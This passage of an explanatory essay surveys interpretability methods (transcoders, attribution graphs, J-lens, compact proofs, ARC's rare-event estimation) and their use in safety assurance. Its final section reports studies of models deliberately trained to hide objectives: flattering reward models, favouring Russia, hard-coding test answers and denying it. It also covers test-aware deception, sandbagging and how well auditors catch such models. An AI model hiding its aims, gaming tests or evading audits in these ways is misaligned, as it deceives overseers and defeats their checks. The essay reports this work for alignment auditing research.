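where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths in the first three layers, and D₁₃ holds the weights through which the first layer's features contribute to the third. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. As with the autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features. Without the links across layers, one concept often shows up as a long chain of nearly identical features, each activating the next. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder without these links produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row.

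Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model that only partly matches the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, and add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction. The result gives exactly the same answer as the original, but only because the error terms make up for whatever the features missed.

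The researchers use this to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An edge shows how much one node contributes to another, which is the first node's strength multiplied by the weight between them. If a Dallas feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a Texas feature is 1.5, the edge is 3. If the only other edge into the Texas feature is −1, its total input is 2. The contributions can be added because the attention patterns are fixed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove those that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent.

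### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph concerns Amodei's example about Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 alongside *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A model could produce this answer by recalling a similar sentence from its training data, without representing Texas.

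The graph contains the two steps that Amodei described, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that operates alongside them. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital, which also leads to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on Claude itself by pushing groups of features below zero. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "name a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

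The swap is good evidence for the Texas step. If the model had only recalled a sentence about Dallas, changing the state would not have produced the right capital for the new one. But the experiments tested the direction of each effect more than its size. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the researchers usually altered several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. Their graphs predict in much more detail how changing any feature at any layer would affect every other feature.

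The same method gave a less tidy account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features determines that the answer ends in 5, others estimate its size, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed those for a final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. Haiku seems to use a collection of overlapping rules rather than a single algorithm that people could write down, as they could for the small modular addition network.

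### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, and the published examples are the successful cases. They wrote that even in these cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage more formally, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers. These are the results for the largest transcoder they trained on each:

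| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token (a word or piece of one) | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, where 0 is perfect | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's error was nearly twice the 18-layer model's, even though its transcoder had three times as many features. The researchers also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers and no error terms. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To leave out easy cases, they had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The match rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text, but it depends on the original model's attention layers, which the transcoder does not replace.

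Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or words rather than error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the answer. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so about two-fifths of the influence on the answer came from error terms.

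Error terms can dominate on unusual prompts. When a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals asked Claude for a program to search for passwords, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This matters for coverage in HRAD's sense because developers most need an explanation when a model's input is unlike its training data.

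Other gaps would remain even if the error were zero:

- **Attention.** Claude was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945, from a list. The graph traced its answer to a feature for the correct option, but could not show how the model knew which option was correct. The choice depended on attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.
- **Inactive features.** Claude has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why it answers a question, one may need to know which features are not active, and there are millions of those.
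- **Different mechanisms.** A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs in a different way from the layer itself. When the researchers altered features, the effects in the replacement model resembled those in the original one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers.
- **One prompt at a time.** Each graph explains one answer to one prompt. The researchers also tried to read the connections that hold across all prompts, and found most of them hard to interpret outside narrow areas such as addition.

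*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) addressed the first of these gaps by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces graphs for models with public weights, so outside researchers can look for other gaps.

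A missing feature can also be ambiguous. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active before the second line begins, and altering them changes how the line ends. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, either the model had not chosen a rhyme in advance or the transcoder had no feature for the model's chosen word, and they could not tell which from the graphs.

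### Splitting weights and putting activations into words

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, whereas autoencoders and transcoders divide up its activations. Researchers look for simpler parts that add up to the original weights, such that each input needs only a few of them. One part might hold what a model uses to link cities to states, and another what it uses to close a bracket. If removing the second part doesn't affect the answer about Dallas, the answer doesn't depend on it. Because the parts add up to the actual weights, researchers aren't studying a separate model that might work differently from the original. But someone still has to work out what each part does, and a part that seems unnecessary on every input the researchers tried might matter on another. The first demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

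Another approach is to have a language model describe activations in ordinary words. An activation oracle is a model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "What is this text about?" In a natural-language autoencoder, one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstructions. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of feature strengths.

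These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but they may contain made-up details. A language model can write a plausible answer from the question alone, or from its general knowledge, whatever the activations contain. A good reconstruction is only a partial safeguard. If a description of the Dallas activations reads "a question about the capital of Texas, from a geography teacher", the second model might reconstruct the activations well from the first half even if the teacher is made up. Researchers can delete the doubtful phrase and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, but this would not help if the two models had come to use the phrase as a code for something else. Even an accurate description of an activation would leave out the steps that produced it.

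### What the J-lens picks out

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that reads words from activations without asking another model to write them. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. Anthropic published the work in July 2026. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

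J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

A model's last step turns its final activations into scores for words. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying this step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and works less well in earlier layers.

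The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears partway through the layers. The researchers replaced the combination of activations for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way across several questions, and the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Evidently, several different computations used the same representation, which would have been hard to show with attribution graphs because each covers only one prompt.

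Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these word patterns can describe. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer. To test whether this small part mattered, they split Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into a J-space part, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the total, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, then swapped in another item using one part or the other, scaling both changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they used the J-space part, compared with 5 per cent when they used the rest.

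Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the strongest J-space contents were removed throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The J-lens therefore seems to reach something important to reasoning, and a person can read its output without labelling millions of features. But it only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also shows the intermediate results of a computation, such as "spider", but not the mechanism that produced them.

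An experiment with a Spanish passage shows how much of Claude's processing lies outside the J-space. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

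## Can an explanation of a network become a guarantee about it?

An attribution graph or a list of J-lens words can show how a model handled the prompts that researchers studied. Developers deciding whether to release the model also need to know how it will handle prompts nobody has tried. To tell them, researchers would have to turn their explanation into a claim about inputs in general and work out how reliable that claim is.

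### Proofs, probabilities and tests

People use the word "guarantee" for three different things:

- **A proof** establishes that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set.
- **A calculated probability** is an estimate, worked out from the network's weights, of how often it will fail on inputs of a stated kind.
- **Confidence from tests** is an inference from inputs that someone has run. If N inputs chosen at random produce no failures, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/N.

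They differ in how much of HRAD's assurance they could provide:

| Requirement | Proof | Calculated probability | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone has to supply it | Someone has to supply it | Someone has to supply it, though people may recognise a failure they never defined |
| Justification | Yes, if the proof follows the network's mechanism instead of trying every input | Yes, though perhaps in a form that nobody can read | No |
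| Coverage | Every input in the stated set | Inputs of the stated kind, including those that cause rare failures | Only failures common enough to turn up |
| Timing | Yes, if someone can finish it before release | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, because testers have to run the system |
| Persistence | Until the weights change, when someone has to repeat the calculation | ARC hopes to update it during training | Until the weights change, when testing starts again |

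For a large language model, only tests are practical today.

### Checking every input

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer, that a program meets a specification. Researchers who verify neural networks mostly prove local robustness. They take one input, such as a photograph that a network labels "cat", and prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers a vast number of images, but they all look almost identical to the original photograph.

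Even this is hard for large networks. An exact proof may have to consider every combination of units that pass on their sums and units that output zero, and ARC's 432-parameter network could have 2¹⁶⁰ such combinations. Faster methods give up some precision, for example by recording only the range of values each unit can take. Suppose one unit outputs y and another outputs 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10, and a third unit adds them. The sum is always 10, but a method that records only these ranges can prove only that it lies between 0 and 20. This loss happens at many points in a real network, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

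In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove claims about a network's behaviour on all its inputs. They argued that existing strategies scale badly partly because they use only the network's layout and ignore what it has learned. Researchers who know how a particular network works may be able to skip most of the checking.

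### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The researchers trained small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Over 151 training runs, the models were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of lists.

Each model's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as a 10. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers in a list are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of lists.

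Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy, so running the program on a particular model gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the program has to use the worst case for that part's effect on accuracy.

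One shortcut relies mainly on the structure of this kind of transformer. The researchers proved, for example, that the model must be right on the list 12, 40, 7, 25 if it is right on all simpler lists that end in 25, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 7. The program therefore needs to consider only lists with up to three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the explanation of the attention head. Since the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest, the program can treat them as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

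| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the explanation of the attention head as well | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

All three figures describe the same models. The guaranteed accuracy falls because a shorter proof has to assume the worst case more often. Some of the loss arises because the method finds the worst case separately for two quantities that depend on the same number, as with adding y and 10 − y. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the part that depends on the shared number into one of the two quantities before finding the worst cases. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9 per cent accuracy.

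Better explanations gave better guarantees. Some of the short proofs treat the attention weights as a single pattern that depends only on a number's size. Gross and colleagues found that the closer a model's real weights came to that pattern, the higher the accuracy they could prove with a proof of the same length. This makes compact proofs a useful test of an explanation. An empty explanation can pass causal scrubbing, but it doesn't shorten the proof, which still has to check every list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it, and cites two later papers that develop the method.

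Compact proofs would also help developers check whether an explanation still applies after further training. The mathematical argument holds for any weights, so they would only have to run the program again. If training had replaced the mechanism that the explanation describes, the guaranteed accuracy would probably drop.

But these results are far from what a safety case would need. Reporting the largest of four numbers is a very simple task, and the middle proof still lost more than four percentage points. A developer worried about catastrophic outputs would want to prove that they occur on perhaps fewer than one input in a billion.

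### Why small errors ruin long proofs

Gross and colleagues ran into a more basic obstacle when they tried to simplify each of the matrices that together determine the attention weights. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the combined error was small too. But they could not explain why the errors did not build up, so their proof had to assume the worst case, in which they did. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

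Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1, because most of the errors cancel. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the signs differ, and the only way to show this may be to calculate every error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason people could understand for why a network's errors don't accumulate. If so, larger networks may work reliably without anyone being able to prove it concisely. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with arguments about what typically happens.

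### Failures too rare to sample

ARC, which funded that research, had been developing such arguments since at least 2022. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think they are related. One ARC researcher gives the example of estimating what fraction of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. There is no obvious reason for even or odd to be more common, or for one number's result to be related to another's, so a sensible estimate is half. The researcher notes that mathematicians needed fairly advanced techniques to prove that the two are equally common in the long run, and have not proved that the results are unrelated.

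A heuristic argument can be wrong. ARC conjectures that whenever one fails, there is a reason in the structure of the problem, and that someone could point out the reason and correct the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

This kind of reasoning could reveal failures that testing cannot. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion runs. A tester who runs it a million times has only a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. A million clean runs support the claim that the rate is below about 3 in a million, but that limit is 3,000 times the actual rate. If the model answers a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day.

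Suppose someone looks inside the model and finds that it fails only when three conditions hold together, each of which holds in one run in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. A million test runs are enough to measure each condition, since each will occur about a thousand times. ARC's version uses three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring how often they coincide by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring them separately would take about three million.

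The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same unusual prompt tends to cause all three, the failure could happen as often as once in a thousand runs, and the estimate would be a million times too low. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the explanation of how the conditions are related.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given an explanation of a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. For example, 10,000 runs of a network that answers "yes" half the time typically give that proportion to within about half a percentage point, so the method would have to be at least that accurate in the same time. ARC asks only for a match because some networks are partly arbitrary, and for those no method does better than checking cases.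 It expects the method to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

A mechanistic method may not rely on the assumption that untested inputs are like tested ones. If a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0 but a hundred test inputs all give 1, a statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's method would change the estimate only for those hundred inputs and keep it at 0 for the rest until there was an explanation of why the network outputs 1. ARC wants this caution because a model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests.

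To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the method to answer many related questions, chosen at random, with the same explanation. The explanation also can be no longer than roughly the length of the network's parameters. ARC conjectures that a program could build it by following the network's training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. They could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and an algorithm would use them to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. This is quite different from what HRAD's founders wanted. Developers would have an estimate and a reason to trust the method that produced it, but they might have no idea how their system reasons. In principle this could still give them justification and coverage, but it would help them much less in deciding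 how to respond to a failure that the estimate did not cover.

ARC also admits that it has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Until it has one, nobody can prove the principle or refute it.

### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC first tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in real language models with one, two and four layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed each model random text of a fixed kind, such as strings of Spanish words, and estimated how often it would predict a particular token next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true values. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

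They tried two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, tests those much more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for having done so:

probability = average of (p ÷ q) × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p is an input's natural probability and q is its probability in the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than it naturally is, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

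The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's final activations and doesn't require any examples of the rare output. In its best version, Wu and Hilton split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would lead to the rare token.

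Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. This disappointed ARC because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, and developers who can find one can already add it to the training data. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Anyone can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A model with a secret trigger could be equally hard to search.

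Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts of a language model's activations are not always independent, and extreme values in the activations make the difference matter. The paper also describes splitting a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each reached by a tenth of the inputs that reached the stage before, which is common enough for sampling to measure. This method needs a score for how close an input is to the failure, which a well-hidden trigger might not provide.

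Wu and Hilton also studied only single tokens and inputs whose words were chosen independently. A harmful plan would unfold over many steps in response to real events, so even very good estimates for single tokens would leave most of the safety problem unsolved.

### Wider networks with random weights

After this, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC moved to simpler networks where it could develop the theory. In 2025 it found a method that performed as well as sampling on the geometric problem of estimating how often a random point satisfies a list of randomly chosen conditions. It then turned to MLPs with random weights, which are networks made only of layers of ordinary units.

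*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the resulting method on networks with up to 256 units in each layer. With four hidden layers, a network of that width has about 330,000 weights, far more than the AlgZoo networks, but it is untrained. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average, how much it varies and how pairs of units vary together. More accurate versions also track relationships among three or four units. In a wide random network these relationships are weak, so the method can ignore the more complicated ones without much error.

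For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. AIcrowd, which runs ARC's public contest, reports that the methods break down as depth grows. The methods also often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the software.

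The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a unit's value would exceed 3 in each of 205 random networks, where this ranged from fairly common to extremely unlikely. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, around 100 times too rare for that many runs to detect, its error was under 30 per cent. It remained better than the alternatives down to about one in 50 million, while sampling at those probabilities is worse than guessing zero.

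This is the best evidence so far that someone can calculate the probability of an event they have never seen. These networks are the easiest case, though, because their weights are random and so contain no hidden mechanisms. ARC wants to extend the method to trained networks by specifying which rare combinations of units it should track, but has not worked out how.

If a method for calculating the probability of a dangerous event succeeded, developers could use it to train a model to make that event less likely, as well as to measure the risk. Ordinary training may never encounter the event, in which case it does nothing to prevent it. Wu and colleagues tried training on their estimates by teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

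A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubted that the explanations would include what matters most. Explanations have limited room, so it makes sense to fill them with whatever helps the network perform well in training. A mechanism that makes a model misbehave only after release doesn't help with that, and the participant saw no way to include it without also including every other detail irrelevant to training performance. Someone at ARC replied that by 2026 it had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, but ARC has not yet shown that these answers work on a trained network.

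### Too many possible circuits

Proofs and estimates both start from an explanation, which can be hard to find. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and researchers use shortcuts to choose among them. In a 2025 analysis cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham found that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable even for simple networks. These results concern the hardest cases, and the networks that companies train may be easier.

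The shortcuts also limit what researchers can find. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that methods fast enough for large language models usually assume that each part of the network does one job. These methods also test for an algorithm researchers have specified in advance, so they cannot discover one nobody has thought of. Different methods can also give different circuits for the same behaviour.

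More than one explanation of a network can be right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits in small trained networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of each circuit that passed strict causal tests. This could happen because nobody specifies what the values inside a trained network stand for. For example, a unit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes AND if 1 stands for "true". If 1 stands for "false", it computes OR, since its output is then "true" whenever at least one input is.

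Having more than one explanation does no harm if they all make the same predictions for every input, as AND and OR do here. It is a problem if researchers have compared the explanations on only some inputs, as the two accounts of the XOR network showed. A compact proof is safer in this respect, because the program checks the actual weights and its guarantee is valid whichever explanation suggested the proof.

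Cryptographic results also indicate that someone could plant behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal. This is one reason ARC wants to follow networks through training.

### What counts as harm

Even a perfect proof about a network covers only its numerical inputs and outputs. Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant, and someone proves that it never commands a valve to open when the pressure reading is above 50. Whether this keeps anyone safe depends on what is behind the valve, whether the sensor works and whether 50 is the right limit, none of which is in the network's weights.

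*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework that makes these assumptions explicit. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the plant, the world model would include the pipes, the sensors and the ways they can fail, and the specification might be that toxic gas never reaches the people who work there.

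The world model can leave things out, but it should cover every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification. Where the facts are uncertain, it should err on the side of caution if feasible. Engineers might manage this for a chemical plant. For a general assistant, the world model would have to predict what millions of people do with its answers. A cautious model would allow for someone misusing almost any useful answer, so no useful assistant could pass. Similarly, worst-case assumptions about small errors made the guarantee in the compact proofs worthless. A less cautious model might leave out the way harm actually occurs. MIRI had pointed to the same gap in cryptographers' proofs, and a more powerful verifier would not close it.

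ARC's plan has a similar component, a "catastrophe detector" that classifies a model's outputs. ARC suggests building one from several copies of an advanced language model that check whether an output is suspicious. Wu and Hilton give a simpler example, in which "the model writes buggy code" means that GPT-4 says "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs. Such definitions are precise enough to calculate with, and nobody has to write down what a bug or a catastrophe is. But they include any mistakes made by the model doing the judging. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could produce a catastrophic output that the detector accepts, and a correct calculation would then give a reassuringly low probability of catastrophe.

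The calculation also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC accepts that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask for help with homework, so these frequencies have to come from observation. If the inputs change after release, the probability no longer applies. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might encounter. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident, because otherwise nonsense inputs would cause false alarms.

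## Would interpretability expose a model that hides its aims?

Nobody can yet prove or calculate how a large language model will behave on untested inputs, so developers rely on tests. Tests are least informative about a model that has aims its developers would reject, recognises when it is being tested, and behaves well until the test ends. During the test, its answers match those of an honest model but its internal computation differs, so interpretability could contribute most in this case.

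A rule from probability theory shows how little the tests may contribute:

odds of deception after passing = odds before × (chance that a deceptive model passes ÷ chance that an honest model passes)

Suppose an honest model always passes a set of 100 tests, while a deceptive model has a 99 per cent chance of recognising each test and fails any it doesn't recognise. The deceptive model passes all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a clean record reduces the odds of deception to a little over a third of their earlier value. If the deceptive model recognises every test, a clean record does not change the odds, however many tests the developers run.

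A tool that reads the model's activations could do better even if it made mistakes. Suppose it raises an alarm for 80 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of deception by 16, and the absence of an alarm divides them by nearly 5. But developers need to know the tool's error rates to do this calculation, and they have no collection of naturally deceptive models on which to measure them. Researchers therefore build models with hidden aims and ask auditors who do not know the aims to find them.

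### The auditing game

By 2019, Olah's team had devised an early version of this, a game in which a researcher looked for a secret change to an image classifier without seeing the pictures it got wrong. According to Hubinger, the team wanted methods that would reliably catch a problem without having to "get lucky". The classifier was an easy target in one respect, because nobody had trained it to conceal anything.

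Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extended the game to language models in 2025, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's makers gave it a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model gives users whatever it expects a reward model to score highly, even when this is bad for them.

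*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The study also introduced a useful interview technique in which auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may bring out things the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

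Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate well. People can also play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

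Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Interpretability's contribution beyond the search is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the 2025 agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the documents about the invented study, and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have been largely an indirect way of searching the documents. A developer who has the training data could search it directly, and a real hidden aim might not come from any document that states it.

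Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They used a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the target's activations in words, and built it from a copy of the target model that they trained further only on general text. For example, an auditing agent would get the target to add chocolate to an omelette recipe, read descriptions of its activations as it replied, and find phrases identifying this as a known bias of reward models. Agents with this tool identified the hidden objective without access to the training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder did not do so reliably. They found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the chocolate to the other oddities.

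This is the strongest result so far for interpretability in an auditing game, because the auditors learned something they had not learned from the data or the model's answers. But the researchers chose which layer to read because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. The descriptions also did not help agents find more of the individual oddities. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data found the invented study almost at once without the descriptions.

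### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden objective is a narrow test of a method, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through example conversations in some models and through documents describing it in others. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised examples of confession. These combinations gave 56 models.

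The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| Tool the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
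| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many opening words that the target has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Pushing activations towards honesty did harm because it often made the target admit to faults it did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

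Other interpretability tools helped with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the success rate averaged 46.9 per cent across five tools, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with the tool that supplies opening words. On models with the stricter training against confession, interpretability tools lowered the success rate by an average of between three and four percentage points.

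The tools sometimes found relevant evidence that the auditor did not know how to use. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. Its features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. An experienced researcher might have used the clue better, so these results reflect the auditor's weakness as well as the quality of the tools.

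Even so, interpretability helped least with the models that resisted confession best, which came closest to a model that really hides its aims. Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief, narrow training leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, so an aim that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find than any in their models. They also cite a 2025 study in which auditors working from the outside could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. That study shows that interviews have limits too, but not that interpretability would have overcome them.

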